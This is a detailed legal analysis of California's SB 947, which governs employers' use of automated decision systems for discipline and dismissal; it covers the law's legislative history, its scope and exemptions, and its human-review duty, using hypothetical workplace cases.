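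The supporters' most vivid evidence came from workers, such as couriers, whom the Legislature then left out. The warehouse and call-centre cases fit the final text much better. The law still serves a purpose, because an employee whose manager relies on a flawed score needs a human check as much as a courier does.

### The case against it

More than 80 organisations had registered opposition by late August. They included the technology industry association TechNet, grocers, hospitals, farmers, restaurants and about a dozen local chambers of commerce. They objected mainly to the cost, arguing that the bill applied to businesses of every size and to low-risk tools, and that a small employer that misread it could face expensive litigation.

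The coalition also argued in April that employers would have to give workers confidential material from workplace investigations, such as what colleagues had said about them. It saw no reason for a dismissed worker to know which company had made the software. It wanted contractors excluded from the bill, arguing that a contract already sets the terms of a limited job. It also warned that the bill would discourage companies from developing tools that help reduce bias.

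The point about bias is the hardest to assess. A well-tested system might judge workers more consistently than a manager with favourites, but the legislative analyses cite no evidence from the coalition that a duty to check the output would stop anyone from building such a system. The Assembly privacy committee gave an example on the other side. In 2015 Amazon found that an experimental hiring system was excluding women because it had learned from ten years of résumés that came mostly from men. The company decided against automating its hiring, which suggests that human scrutiny can improve such tools or at least stop the bad ones.

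Uber and Lyft argued that SB 947 would impose rules that conflict with two existing laws. AB 1340, passed in 2025, gives rideshare drivers the right to organise and to bargain over deactivations and appeals. Proposition 22, an earlier voter-approved ballot measure, guarantees app-based drivers' status as contractors and provides for appeals when a company deactivates them. The companies also said that the bill's limit on customer ratings would apply even when bad ratings came with reports of serious safety incidents. The Senate labor committee asked McNerney to consider how the bill would fit with the two existing laws. AB 1340 covers only rideshare drivers, so it does not help parcel couriers.

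Cities, counties and school districts objected to being covered. The League of California Cities and the California State Association of Counties said that nobody had given them specific examples of local governments misusing these systems. Local governments' union contracts already let employees appeal personnel decisions, and the two associations expected data requests to take up small human resources departments' time. They also disliked the exemption for union contracts, which applies only if the contract explicitly waives the law and provides "protection from algorithmic management". They feared this could draw essential clinical systems in public hospitals into bargaining.

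### Which objections the amendments met

By the end, legislators had accepted nearly all of the Chamber's specific demands. They replaced "assist" with "primarily relies" and removed workers' right to see the evidence the reviewer collected. They also dropped the duties to name the vendor and hand over impact assessments, along with the limit on ratings, the predictive ban, the private right of action and the coverage of contractors.

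The coalition still opposed the bill. The Senate's floor analysis quoted its warning that any misstep would lead to costly litigation. That argument was stronger before June, when the bill would still have let workers sue. Public agencies can still take an employer to court, so some risk remained, but it was much smaller. The same analysis listed Uber, Lyft and DoorDash as opponents on 26 August, five days after legislators had removed contractors from the bill. The list may have been based on their earlier letters.

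The coalition's remaining objection was to the basic design. SB 947 has no exemption for small businesses and does not separate low-risk tools from high-risk ones. An employer with six staff must check a score before relying primarily on it to dismiss someone, just as Amazon must. This is defensible, because losing a job harms an employee as much at a small firm as at a large one. But the small firm will find it harder to set up a review, and the only person available to do it may be the manager who wanted the dismissal.

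Local governments won fewer concessions. The Assembly replaced the requirement for a copy of 12 months of data with one for a description of the data, and the removal of private lawsuits reduced local governments' legal exposure. But legislators kept them covered by the bill and did not rewrite the exemption for union contracts.

### Why Newsom signed this time

Newsom signed SB 947 on his last day to act on bills from his final scheduled legislative session. The governor's press release that day, *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), presented the new laws as first-in-the-nation worker protections. He said AI should expand opportunity and not "come at the expense of workers and families", according to *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026), a news site's report based on material from his office. He did not explain in those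 remarks why he had signed a successor to a bill he had vetoed.

Differences between the two bills partly explain why the governor signed SB 947. It lacked the notices before use and the limit on customer ratings, the two features he had criticised most directly. It concentrated on discipline and dismissal, where he had said he shared McNerney's concern. However, it did not satisfy his request to assess the privacy regulations first. In April the Senate labor committee asked what gaps in those regulations the bill was meant to fill, and the Senate's August floor analysis contained no answer. The final law leaves the regulations in force alongside its own rules.

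Politics is another part of the explanation. Johnson's *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (2026), written for the news organisation CalMatters, reports that labor leaders told Newsom his decisions on nine AI bills would affect their support for any presidential run. Many expect him to seek the Democratic nomination for 2028, and in September he had visited South Carolina, the first state to vote in that primary. An earlier version of the story, republished as Lost Coast Outpost's *On AI, Newsom Gives Labor Only Some of What It Demanded* (2026), dates the pressure to February, after the veto of SB 7. The pressure came from the AFL-CIO, the country's largest union federation, its California branch, and union leaders from several other states. In September the AFL-CIO's president, Liz Shuler, wrote to Newsom that the nine bills were "a floor" for protecting workers.

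Newsom signed seven of the nine bills and vetoed two that concerned health care workers. CalMatters changed its headline from "only some" to "most" because the first version appeared before he had announced all his decisions. An AFL-CIO spokesman told Johnson it was too soon to discuss an endorsement.

The signing also let Newsom draw a contrast with President Trump. *Newsom Sticks It to Trump, Signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that a day earlier Trump had hosted AI executives at the White House and announced that they had made a "morally binding" agreement on safety. Newsom said that "super intelligence is clearly not coming from the White House". Shuler drew the same contrast in the statement published by the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), and said that companies had spent millions of dollars trying to defeat the bills.

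These motives are hard to separate. The two vetoes show that union pressure did not always decide what Newsom did, and the amendments had given him a reasonable ground for treating SB 947 differently from SB 7. But he could have vetoed the bill again to wait for evidence about the privacy regulations, and the unions had made a second veto politically risky. The most likely explanation is that the amendments made the bill easy to sign and the presidential race gave him a political reason to sign it.

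Lorena Gonzalez, president of the federation that sponsored the bill, accepted the result with some regret. "It should be a stronger bill," she told CalMatters, though she insisted that nobody should suffer the indignity of being fired by an algorithm without human oversight. The Lost Coast Outpost version of the story lists coverage of contractors, the right to sue and an appeals process as things the bill had lost. The bill did lose the first two, but no version of SB 947 contained an appeals process.

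Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls at Kaiser Permanente, called Newsom's decisions "a big win for us", though she was unhappy about the vetoes. She told Johnson she had struggled with software that scores her empathy, because she has a hoarse voice. SB 947 allows her employer to keep scoring her empathy, but someone will have to check whether the score is right before the company disciplines her mainly because of it.

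## Which employers, workers and systems are covered, and which uses are banned

Software that scores a Kaiser employee's empathy is an automated decision system under almost any reading of SB 947. Many other tools are harder to classify, partly because the definition was not written for workplaces. Legislators copied it almost word for word from the Government Code section that requires the state's Department of Technology to list the high-risk systems state agencies use. AB 2885 made it California's uniform definition in 2024, according to the Senate labor committee's analysis on CalMatters' bill-tracking page.

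### What makes a tool an ADS

Section 1520(c), in the enacted text that GovBuddy reproduces, has four elements, and a tool must meet all of them.

SB 947 covers a tool only if it is a computational process derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or artificial intelligence. The bill defines artificial intelligence, roughly, as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs. It does not define data analytics, which could mean anything from a large predictive model to a weekly average. It is least clear whether the bill covers fixed rules. Suppose a manager sets payroll software to issue a warning after a worker's third late arrival. The employer can argue that this rule did not come from any analysis of data. The worker can reply that sorting arrivals into "late" and "on time" and counting them is analysis.

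The process must issue "simplified output", such as a score, classification or recommendation. This would include a "distracted driving" label applied to video from a delivery van, but not the raw video itself. The statute defines "ADS output" much more broadly, to include any information, data or assumptions that an ADS generates. So if a tool qualifies as an ADS because it scores agents, its written explanation of a score is also ADS output. A manager who ignores the score but dismisses an agent because of the explanation is still relying on the system.

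A tool is an ADS only if the employer also uses it to "assist or replace human discretionary decisionmaking". Because assisting is enough, a tool can be an ADS even if managers give it little weight. The California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations are narrower, covering only technology that "replaces or substantially replaces" human decisions, according to Paul Hastings' *California Enacts New AI Safety and Transparency Laws*. In April, legislators removed "assist" from SB 947's review duty but kept it in the definition, so the three bans apply to a tool that managers give little weight, but the review and notice duties do not. The word "discretionary" narrows the definition slightly. For example, if the law forbids a driver with an expired licence to drive, his employer has no discretion over whether software takes him off the rota.

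Finally, the tool must materially affect people, though SB 947 does not define "materially". A model that chooses between paper suppliers would fail this test, and so might a leaderboard that no manager consults.

The definition excludes calculators, databases, datasets and other compilations of data, along with spam filters, firewalls, antivirus software and tools that manage identity and access.

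### A spreadsheet, a badge log, a score and a chatbot

A supervisor who keeps call times in a spreadsheet has a compilation of data, and if she adds up a column, she is using the spreadsheet as a calculator. Neither is an automated decision system. But if she writes a formula that weights call times, repeat calls and customer ratings, ranks all 200 agents and turns the bottom ten red, that process classifies people by analysing data. It would be strange to exempt it just because she built it herself instead of buying WorkTime. A court would probably reject an employer's argument that the formula is still a calculator, because nearly every scoring system is arithmetic and that reading would leave very little of the definition.

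A log of badge swipes falls outside the definition of an ADS both because it comes from an access-management tool and because it is a compilation of data. A supervisor who sees in the log that an agent arrived 40 minutes late on four mornings can discipline him without any check or notice under SB 947. The log may be wrong, since an agent who follows a colleague through an open door leaves no swipe. But SB 947 covers such errors only if another program, which would be an ADS, turns the swipes into something like an attendance score.

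WorkTime's productivity rankings clearly meet every element once a manager uses them to judge someone. An employer that used only team averages to decide how many people to schedule on Mondays could argue that the tool didn't assist any decision about an individual. But it would still have to explain why staffing levels don't materially affect the people it schedules.

A chatbot can count as an ADS for some uses and not others. If a supervisor describes a worker's record, asks whether to dismiss him and is told yes, the chatbot has issued a recommendation that assists a discretionary decision. If she has already decided and only asks it to make the dismissal letter politer, it has neither made a recommendation nor assisted the decision. A page of arguments for and against dismissal is a less clear case, because it helps her decide but is hard to call simplified output. The statute covers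 artificial intelligence without separating predictive from generative AI, so asking a chatbot whether to dismiss someone should count. An employer might argue that legislators were not thinking of chatbots, because the Assembly privacy committee wrote in its June analysis that these systems "typically" use predictive AI, which it distinguished from generative AI such as ChatGPT, but "typically" leaves room for exceptions.

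### The charge that the law covers low-risk tools

The business coalition objected that SB 947 regulated "even low-risk applications". The California Farm Bureau's *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026) repeated the complaint in September, two weeks after legislators had cut the bill down. The complaint fairly describes the definition of an ADS, which probably includes software that reorders a housekeeper's tasks. Legislators could have used the Government Code's narrower definition of "high-risk" systems, which is limited to decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect.

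But meeting the definition alone places few obligations on an employer. Under SB 947, a hotel that uses HoTSOS does not have to register the software, test it or tell anyone about it, as long as the hotel avoids the three banned uses. The review and notice duties apply only to discipline and dismissal, and dismissal is not a low-risk use. The final text is mostly tailored to cases where people lose their jobs solely because of automated tools. The coalition had said it appreciated concerns about such cases, but that the bill was "not tailored to those scenarios".

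The complaint is stronger for minor discipline, because an employer that relies mainly on software when giving a written warning about lateness must follow the same procedure as for a dismissal. A shop owner may also have to guess whether a fixed rule in the payroll program counts as data analytics.

### Employers, including public bodies and staffing agencies

SB 947 treats anyone who controls a person's wages, hours or working conditions as an employer, even if they do so indirectly or through an agent. An employer cannot avoid the law by paying an outside company to make its personnel decisions. The definition has no minimum number of employees, and it explicitly includes cities, counties, school districts, transit districts, community colleges and the California State University. The act also declares its subject a matter of statewide concern so that it binds charter cities, which otherwise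 run their own municipal affairs.

SB 947 covers the University of California only if its regents agree. The surveillance law that Newsom signed on the same day names the university without this condition (GovBuddy, *AB 1883*, 2026). Until the regents agree, SB 947 may not stop a university hospital from dismissing a clerk on a score alone.

The definition also covers labor contractors, including those that supply farm workers and workers from abroad. Suppose a staffing agency supplies and pays 50 of the call centre's agents, while the call centre sets their hours and scores their calls. Both companies probably count as employers. If one agent's score falls and the call centre tells the agency not to send her back, each company may claim that the other made the decision. SB 947 does not specify which of them must check the score and write the notice.

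AB 1883 expressly lists businesses that get workers through a labor contractor, and SB 947 does not. The call centre could argue that legislators left such businesses out of SB 947 on purpose, but that argument looks weak because the general definition already covers anyone who controls working conditions. The agency and the call centre would still be wise to specify in their contract who does the review.

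### Employees, contractors and the leftover word "worker"

An employee is "any person employed by an employer", and to employ someone is to "engage, suffer, or permit" them to work. The bill also protected independent contractors until August, when legislators deleted the broad definition of "worker" that covered them.

App-based drivers are contractors under Proposition 22, so the deletion of contractors from SB 947 leaves them uncovered. A driver who loses access to the app overnight because of a low rating has no right under the bill to a human check or a notice. He has only the company's appeals process and, if he carries passengers, any union agreement eventually reached under AB 1340. In their letter to the Senate labor committee, Uber and Lyft argued that such agreements are better than a statute because the parties can update them as technology changes. That is an advantage, but drivers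 get it only once an agreement is reached.

A worker is not a contractor just because a business calls her one. "Suffer" has its old meaning of "allow" here, so a business can employ a person by letting her work for it. California courts have read these words broadly. In *Dynamex* (2018), the state Supreme Court held that a business must treat a worker as an employee unless it proves that she is free from its control, does work outside its usual business, and has an independent trade. The Legislature later wrote this test into the Labor Code, with exceptions for many occupations.

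The call centre might classify 30 agents who work from home as freelancers. But it sets their shifts and scores their calls, and answering calls is its whole business, so they are very likely employees whom SB 947 would protect. In practice, though, the company won't send notices to people it regards as freelancers, and a dismissed agent would have to win the dispute over her status before anyone looked at her score. Drivers covered by Proposition 22 can't gain protection this way.

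Contractors have one other argument for being covered. When legislators replaced "worker" with "employee" in August, they left "worker" in the ban on predicting and punishing the exercise of legal rights, but deleted the definition of that word. The ban forbids "an employer" to act against "a worker". Uber is an employer because it has office staff, and a driver could argue that legislators kept "worker" there because they meant a wider group than employees.

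The more likely explanation is haste. The word "deactivation" also remains in a clause on what employers must prove, although legislators removed it from the duties that clause enforces. The Senate's floor analysis stated that the amendments removed independent contractors from the bill's coverage. The argument is worth raising on a driver's behalf, but it is not a reliable one.

### Discipline, termination and layoffs

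SB 947 defines neither "disciplinary" nor "termination". A suspension for missing a quota is clearly disciplinary, but the status of a performance improvement plan is less clear. Employers often describe these plans as support, but a plan that threatens dismissal if a score does not rise within 30 days closely resembles a final warning. The section on retaliation lists firing, threats of firing, demotion and suspension. That list serves a different purpose, but it suggests what legislators regarded as punishment.

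Layoffs matter more, because an employer can use one ranking to end many jobs at once. Suppose the call centre decides to cut 60 of its 200 jobs and dismisses the 60 agents with the lowest scores. The company could argue that it eliminated positions and did not terminate anyone for what they did. It could add that legislators knew how to address layoffs explicitly, since they passed SB 951 in the same week. According to Xinhua, that law applies only when AI or automation "wholly or substantially" causes the displacement.

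The agents have the better argument. The company decided how many jobs to cut and, separately, whose. The second decision ended particular people's employment because of their scores, which is a termination in the ordinary sense of the word. A mistaken score also harms an agent just as much whether her employer calls the result a firing or a layoff. SB 951 doesn't fill the gap, because it concerns why jobs disappear. If a chatbot took over the calls and the company then used scores to choose which agents to keep, both laws could apply.

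A temporary layoff is a harder case because the agent may come back. So is declining to renew a fixed-term contract because of a score. Either way, the employer can avoid the question by having someone check the scores anyway.

### Breaking other laws and inferring protected status

The first of the three bans in section 1522(a) prohibits an employer from using a system to "prevent compliance with or violate" labor, workplace safety, employment or civil rights law. Most of the conduct this covers was already illegal, so the ban mainly adds a separate violation with a $500 penalty. The phrase "prevent compliance" extends the ban a little further. If a hotel's task software assigned housekeepers too many rooms to take their legal rest breaks, the hotel could not defend itself by pointing to a handbook that tells them to take breaks.

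It is less certain whether an employer can break this rule by accident. The Assembly privacy committee paraphrased it as a ban on systems that result in a violation, which would cover a manager who didn't know what the software was doing. The statute forbids an employer to "use an ADS to" violate the law, and an employer could argue that those words imply intent. That argument would help least where the underlying law doesn't require intent, because using the system would then break that law whatever the employer intended.

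An employer also may not use an ADS to infer an employee's protected status under section 12940 of the Government Code, part of the state's main employment discrimination law. Protected characteristics include race, religion, disability, medical condition, sex, age, sexual orientation and veteran status. The inference is unlawful even if the employer never acts on it. For example, a company could not use software to guess which employees are pregnant, even if it only wanted to plan cover for their leave.

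Some tools come close to this line without obviously crossing it. In its June 2026 analysis of the bill, the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment quoted the UC Berkeley Labor Center on products that predict whether a worker will become pregnant and wearable devices that detect fatigue on construction sites. Predicting a future pregnancy is not quite the same as inferring a worker's present status, though an employer would be unwise to rely on the difference. A fatigue detector protects workers from accidents, but if it flags the same roofer every afternoon, it may in effect reveal a medical condition.

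The rule has no exception for good motives, which gives some support to the coalition's argument about bias. An employer that wants to test whether its scores disadvantage one racial group needs to know its employees' race. If many have declined to state it, software can estimate it from their names and addresses, but SB 947 appears to forbid that. The employer can still run the test on employees who reported their race.

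### What "and" does in the ban on predicting and punishing

Until July, the remaining ban barred employers from using an ADS to "predict or take adverse action against a worker" for exercising legal rights, but legislators then changed "or" to "and".

Legislators deliberately replaced "or" with "and" in this rule. Under the earlier wording, an employer would have broken it either by predicting which agents might file wage claims or by taking adverse action. The employer must now do both to break the rule. Courts occasionally read "and" as "or" when the context demands it, but the deliberate change makes that difficult here.

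The change also affects employers that don't need to predict anything. If the call centre already knows that an agent filed a wage claim and adjusts its scheduling software to give her the worst shifts, this ban may not apply, because the call centre has predicted nothing. The ban on using an ADS to violate labor law should still apply, since retaliation for a wage claim is already illegal.

An employer accused of breaking the rule could make two further arguments from the wording. The first is that a worker who has not yet filed a claim has not exercised any right, so she cannot have been punished for exercising one. A court ought to reject this because it would give the word "predict" no effect. The second is that the software only made the prediction and a manager took the action. This argument is somewhat better, but accepting it would limit the ban to cases in which the software itself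 cuts someone's shifts, and nothing in the legislative analyses suggests that anyone wanted that.

### Union-vulnerability scores after the predictive ban

In August, legislators dropped a separate ban on predictive behaviour analysis, which would have covered much of what is now permitted because of the word "and". When McNerney defended the ban in a debate that CalMatters transcribed, he said that "no one should be punished for things they haven't done".

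The February draft would have made it unlawful even to produce a score such as Perceptryx's Union Vulnerability Index, which flags groups or locations where workers may organise. By July, an employer would have broken that ban only if it meant to use the analysis for an employment-related decision, such as scheduling, promotion or dismissal. An employer that wanted the index only to decide where its executives should give speeches against the union might already have fallen outside the ban.

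Under the enacted law, an employer can compute the index for every branch it owns and study the results. It breaks SB 947 if it uses them to act against workers, for instance by cutting hours at the branch with the highest score. Each person at that branch would have lost hours, though the company might argue that it acted against a location and not "a worker". Federal labor law protects most private-sector employees who organise, so using the index to punish them would probably also break the ban on violating labor law.

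Neither SB 947 nor AB 1883 stops an employer from working out who is likely to join a union. A May draft of AB 1883 would have barred employers from using surveillance tools to infer which workers were engaging in legally protected activity, according to the California Assembly's floor analysis, *AB 1883* (2026), but the version Newsom signed contains no such ban. Workers will find it hard to prove that a later cut in hours came from a score they have never seen.

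Other predictions are now easier to use too. An employer may calculate the chance that each agent will resign, and section 1522(a) does not stop it from dismissing the agent with the highest figure. If the employer relied primarily on that figure, it would still need a human to corroborate it, which seems difficult when the agent has not resigned.

### The union-contract exemption

A union and an employer can opt out of SB 947 if their contract explicitly waives it in clear terms, sets out wages and working conditions, and "provides protection from algorithmic management". A contract signed before the law existed can hardly waive it explicitly, so unionised employers will generally be covered by SB 947 in July 2027 unless they negotiate a waiver first.

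The waiver applies to the entire new part of the Labor Code, including the three bans and the protection against retaliation. Discrimination law and the other laws behind the bans continue to apply. In exchange, the contract must protect employees from algorithmic management, but SB 947 doesn't define that phrase or set a minimum level of protection. A union might obtain a rule that no one loses a job because of a score, which would be stronger than the statute, while a weak union might accept a promise to tell members about new software. Both clauses arguably provide "protection", and a court would have to decide whether the weaker one is enough.

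Local governments feared that this exemption would force hospital systems into bargaining. They also complained, somewhat at odds with the first concern, that following the law or agreeing on a waiver would take the subject out of bargaining. Section 1526.5 does not require anyone to seek a waiver, so a public hospital that wants to keep its clinical software out of negotiations can comply with SB 947 instead. A union could still raise the subject, as it could before.

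### The federal exemption

SB 947 also exempts a system to the extent that it is "reasonably necessary" for an employer to comply with a federal statute, regulation or binding contract. Under that standard, the federal rule doesn't have to name the system. The exemption covers only the development of aircraft for the national airspace and the development of products or services for national security, military, space or defense purposes.

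For example, if an aerospace company's defense contract requires it to watch for leaks of classified designs, and it needs monitoring software to do so, the company can act when the software flags an engineer without having to follow SB 947. The exemption covers only operations under that contract, so it would not cover a score the company used to discipline its call centre staff, or a productivity tracker it installed in the same engineering office for its own reasons.

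The exemption may not cover a case McNerney wanted it to, because he had in mind the operation of aircraft and the text he accepted covers their development. A manufacturer designing a passenger jet can use the exemption, but an airline that uses software to decide whether a pilot is fit to keep flying probably cannot, unless the work also serves a military or security purpose.

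## The ban on relying solely on a system and the duty of human review

When SB 947 covers an employer, an employee and a tool, the employer's duties depend on how heavily it relied on the tool. Section 1522(b), in the enacted text on GovBuddy, forbids relying solely on the tool's output. An employer may rely primarily on the output only if a human corroborates the decision, and it must then also send the postuse notice. An employer that gives the output less weight doesn't have to corroborate the decision or send the notice.

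The statute defines neither "solely" nor "primarily", so an employer has to work out for itself which level it is at.

### A warehouse picker at 71% of target

Suppose a warehouse expects its pickers, who collect items for orders, to scan 100 items an hour. A monitoring tool counts the scans and recommends dismissal for anyone below 75% of target. It flags a picker who recorded 568 scans in an eight-hour shift, or 71% of the 800 expected. Her scanner was broken for two of those hours, and she kept working without it. In the other six hours she averaged about 95 scans an hour, well above the cut-off of 75.

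| What the employer does | Reliance on the tool | Result under SB 947 |
|---|---|---|
| The software cancels her shifts and emails a dismissal letter | Sole | Unlawful |
| A manager clicks "approve" beside her name and looks at nothing else | Sole, or primary without corroboration | Unlawful either way |
| A manager adds up the scan records, gets 568 and dismisses her | Primary | Probably lawful, with a notice |
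| A manager reads the shift log and finds the scanner fault | Primary, until the score fails the check | The employer may not use the score |
| A manager dismisses her mainly for two forklift accidents, and counts the score as one more reason | Lesser | Lawful with no check and no notice |

Section 1522(b) concerns what the employer relied on, and a manager who saw only the 71% before clicking "approve" gave the employer nothing else to rely on. The employer therefore couldn't defend the decision by saying that a person made it. If a court instead found that the employer had relied primarily on the system, the employer would still lose, because clicking "approve" provides no corroboration.

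In the forklift case, the score is just as wrong and may have changed the outcome of a close decision, but nobody has to look at the shift log. The picker won't receive a notice either, so she may never learn that the score played a part.

### How much reliance is "solely" or "primarily"

In its June analysis, reproduced on CalMatters' bill-tracking page, the Assembly Judiciary Committee found "some ambiguity" about how anyone would prove that a decision rested solely or primarily on an ADS. The committee reasoned that unless software can dismiss people by itself, a human has to interpret its output first. It found it hard to imagine a supervisor acting on that output without considering what they already knew about the employee.

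Relying on a manager's general experience seems reasonable in a shop with six staff, but a night supervisor with 150 pickers may never have spoken to the one the system ranks lowest. If an employer could avoid the ban by pointing to that general experience, the ban would cover little beyond dismissals that software carries out unaided. The better reading is that an employer avoids sole reliance only if a human contributes other information that the employer actually used, such as a record, an observation or a conversation.

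"Primarily" is harder to interpret. Suppose a manager gives the productivity score a weight of 40%, attendance 30% and the supervisor's appraisal 30%. The score is the largest factor but counts for less than the other two combined. The employer must have someone check the score if "primarily" means "more than anything else", but not if it means "more than half". Section 515 of the Labor Code defines "primarily" as more than half of an employee's worktime, but only for deciding who is exempt from overtime rules. An employer could cite that definition to support the "more than half" reading, and an agency could answer that legislators knew how to write a numerical test and chose not to write one here.

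Few managers assign percentages to the factors in a decision, so a more practical test is to ask whether the manager would have dismissed the picker if her score had been normal. If he would have, the employer probably didn't rely primarily on the score. If he wouldn't have, the employer may have relied primarily on it, but a minor factor can also decide a close case.

Employers that use several tools could also argue that they don't rely mainly on any one of them. Suppose the warehouse considers only a productivity score, an attendance score and a safety score, each from a different vendor and weighted equally. On a very literal reading, it has relied neither solely on "an ADS" nor primarily on "an ADS output". A court would probably read the singular words to cover several systems, since otherwise an employer could avoid the law by using several systems instead of one.

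### How corroboration works

Section 1522(b)(2) sets no deadline for the human review, but the employer must finish it before telling the employee about the decision. The notice given with the decision must state that a human has already reviewed the decision and corroborated the output. An employer that dismisses the picker on Friday and reviews her records on Monday is therefore too late.

SB 947 has no exception for urgent cases, which could be awkward when an employer needs to act at once. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that this sometimes happens when software flags apparent fraud. It was writing about contractors, whom the law no longer covers, but the same thing happens with employees. If a shop's software flags a cashier for theft and immediately suspends her, the shop could argue that a suspension during an investigation is not disciplinary, especially if it keeps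 paying her. It would be safer for a supervisor to watch the video of the till first, which may take only a few minutes.

The reviewer may consult the data behind the output or other relevant information. The statute lists five examples: evaluations, personnel files, work product, peer reviews and witness interviews. It introduces them with "may include", so an employer can choose among them or use others. CDF Labor Law went further than the statute when it told employers that a manager or human resources officer "will need to review" all five kinds. For the picker, the shift log alone could be enough, even though it isn't on the list.

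Some of these sources may only repeat the score. A supervisor who has read the tool's dashboard all year may write "consistently slow" in the picker's appraisal, and the picker's personnel file may contain three warnings that the same tool generated. The appraisal and the warnings seem to give a reviewer plenty of support for dismissing the picker, but all of it could come from one faulty scanner. SB 947 doesn't exclude such evidence. A careful reviewer would ask how the supervisor knew that the picker was slow.

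The statute is also inconsistent about what the reviewer has to confirm. Section 1522(b)(2) requires a human to corroborate "the decision", while section 1522(c) refers to whether the employer can corroborate "the ADS output". Evidence that supports the decision may not support the output. Two forklift accidents, for example, might justify dismissing the picker without showing that the 71% score is correct. Because the notice has to state that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output, an employer that relies mainly on the score needs to check the score itself.

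The human review also needs to check each person's score. If a warehouse uses a ranking to dismiss 60 pickers, a reviewer who confirms only that the software generally counts scans correctly has not corroborated the 60 individual decisions. A picker with a broken scanner would still lose her job, even if most of the other scores were accurate.

### The reviewer may use the system's own data

Legislators changed this duty on 21 August, which many summaries miss or misstate. Until then, the bill required the employer to have someone carry out "an independent investigation" and gather evidence that supported the decision. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described that version in June as requiring reviewers to conduct their own investigation. Under the enacted law, a human may instead check the decision against data "collected or used to produce the ADS output" or against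 other relevant information, so checking the system's own data is enough.

Legislators changed the notice to the employee to match. It would have stated that a reviewer had investigated independently and compiled evidence, but now states that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output.

The Judiciary Committee read the June draft as requiring a reasonable investigation and at least one other piece of evidence supporting the system's conclusion. It did not consider this a great burden when someone's livelihood was at stake. That reading was sensible, but it no longer fits the law, because an employer can now corroborate a score without any evidence from outside the system.

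Senators could easily have overlooked the loss of the independent investigation. The floor analysis for their final vote listed eight changes the Assembly had made to the bill, but not this one. The new wording appeared only in the summary further down.

The new wording still requires a reviewer who relies on the system's own data to use the data that went into producing the output. A manager who clicks from the 71% score to a page explaining why it is poor has only read more output. He has to use at least the scan records.

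The law forbids employers from relying solely on an ADS, but its definition of an ADS excludes databases and datasets. An employer whose reviewer examines only the system's raw scan records has therefore relied on something besides the ADS, even though the records and the ADS's output came from the same scanners.

How much protection this gives depends on the data. In the delivery-van case, the raw data was video, and anyone who watched it could have seen another car cut the driver off. The picker's raw data is a list of timestamped scans. A reviewer who only adds them up will get 568 and confirm the score, since the broken scanner affected the records as well as the score. A reviewer who looks at the times may notice that nothing happened for two hours and ask why. An agency could argue that someone who missed such an obvious gap did not corroborate anything. But the employer could reply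 that the reviewer used exactly the data the law allows and that it matched the score.

The change also has a reasonable defence. In a letter that the Judiciary Committee quoted, the Chamber of Commerce pointed out that many employers use tracking software because supervisors cannot watch every worker. It argued that these employers could never use the software for personnel decisions if they had to corroborate "every single output" independently. This was an exaggeration, since the duty applied only to outputs that an employer primarily relied on for discipline or dismissal. But on a night shift with no witnesses, the scan records may be the only evidence, and a strict rule could have protected a picker who really had stopped working. Legislators could have dealt with this by requiring outside evidence where it exists. Instead, they let every employer use the system's own data, even when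 other evidence, such as a shift log, is readily available.

SB 947 has a weaker evidence requirement than SB 7, the bill Newsom vetoed. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that advises employers, wrote in 2025 that SB 7 would have required a reviewer to evaluate the output and also consider other information, such as personnel files or witness interviews. But SB 7 would not have required the reviewer to overturn a bad result, whereas SB 947 forbids the employer to use an output that fails the check.

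### What the law does not require of the reviewer

Section 1522(b)(2) describes the reviewer only as "a human". The employer doesn't have to train that person or explain how the tool works. It also doesn't have to allow a minimum time for each case, so a manager could spend 30 seconds on the scan records and still claim to have checked them. California's privacy regulations define human involvement, and the test in European law is whether that involvement is meaningful, but SB 947 contains neither the definition nor the test.

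The reviewer can also be the manager who wanted the dismissal. The supervisor who set the 75% cut-off could check the picker's score himself and report that he agrees with it. That may be unavoidable in a very small business, but even a warehouse with a human resources department doesn't have to involve that department. The employer could also pay an outside company to do the checks, even the one that sold it the tool.

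SB 947 also does not stop the reviewer from using more software. A manager might paste the shift log into a chatbot, ask whether it supports the score, and accept the answer. If he then reads the log himself, he has used the chatbot only as a search aid, but otherwise it is difficult to say that a human has corroborated the score.

The law doesn't require a written record of the review either. CDF Labor Law advises employers to use a trained decision-maker and document each review. This is good advice, particularly because an employer may later have to prove that it complied, but ignoring it does not by itself violate SB 947.

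The law gives the reviewer no power to cancel a dismissal. But if the reviewer concludes that the output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, section 1522(c) forbids the employer to use it, whatever the reviewer's rank. A junior clerk who finds the scanner fault can therefore stop the warehouse manager from relying on the 71%. The clerk may hesitate if the manager decides his next promotion. SB 947 protects employees who "assist in any manner" in its enforcement, and a clerk demoted for rejecting too many scores could try to claim that protection, but it is uncertain whether an internal check counts as enforcement.

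### When the output fails the check

The three grounds for rejecting an output cover different mistakes. The picker's score is inaccurate if the broken scanner failed to record items she picked. It would be incomplete if it left out two hours she had spent training a new colleague. It would be misleading if every number were right but the tool compared her work in an aisle of heavy boxes with that of people picking phone cases.

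An employer may also be unable to corroborate an output even if it finds nothing wrong with it. The vendor might refuse to release the underlying data, or the warehouse might have deleted it. If no other evidence supports the output, the employer cannot use it. Employers therefore have good reason to ask, before buying a tool, what data they can obtain.

SB 947 does not exempt small errors. Suppose the reviewer finds that the picker's correct figure is 73%, not 71%. The score was inaccurate, so on a literal reading the employer cannot use it, even though she is still below the 75% cut-off. A court might excuse a mistake that could not have affected the result. The employer can avoid the dispute by having the tool recalculate the score and checking the new one.

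Looking for a more agreeable reviewer would be riskier. Once the clerk has concluded that the score is misleading, nothing in section 1522(c) allows the employer to use it because a second person disagrees. New evidence might justify another review, for example if the warehouse finds that the scanner was working. The same rule should stop the employer from saving the rejected score for a later warning, since it bars using the output to make "a disciplinary or termination decision" and isn't limited to the decision under review.

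The picker may lose her job anyway. Her employer can disregard the score and dismiss her for the forklift accidents, or for no stated reason if she works at will. The manager might never have looked at her file if the tool had not flagged her, but what started his inquiry doesn't matter under SB 947. An agency could still argue that the new reason is a pretext, and it would have a stronger case if the company had ignored the accidents for a year.

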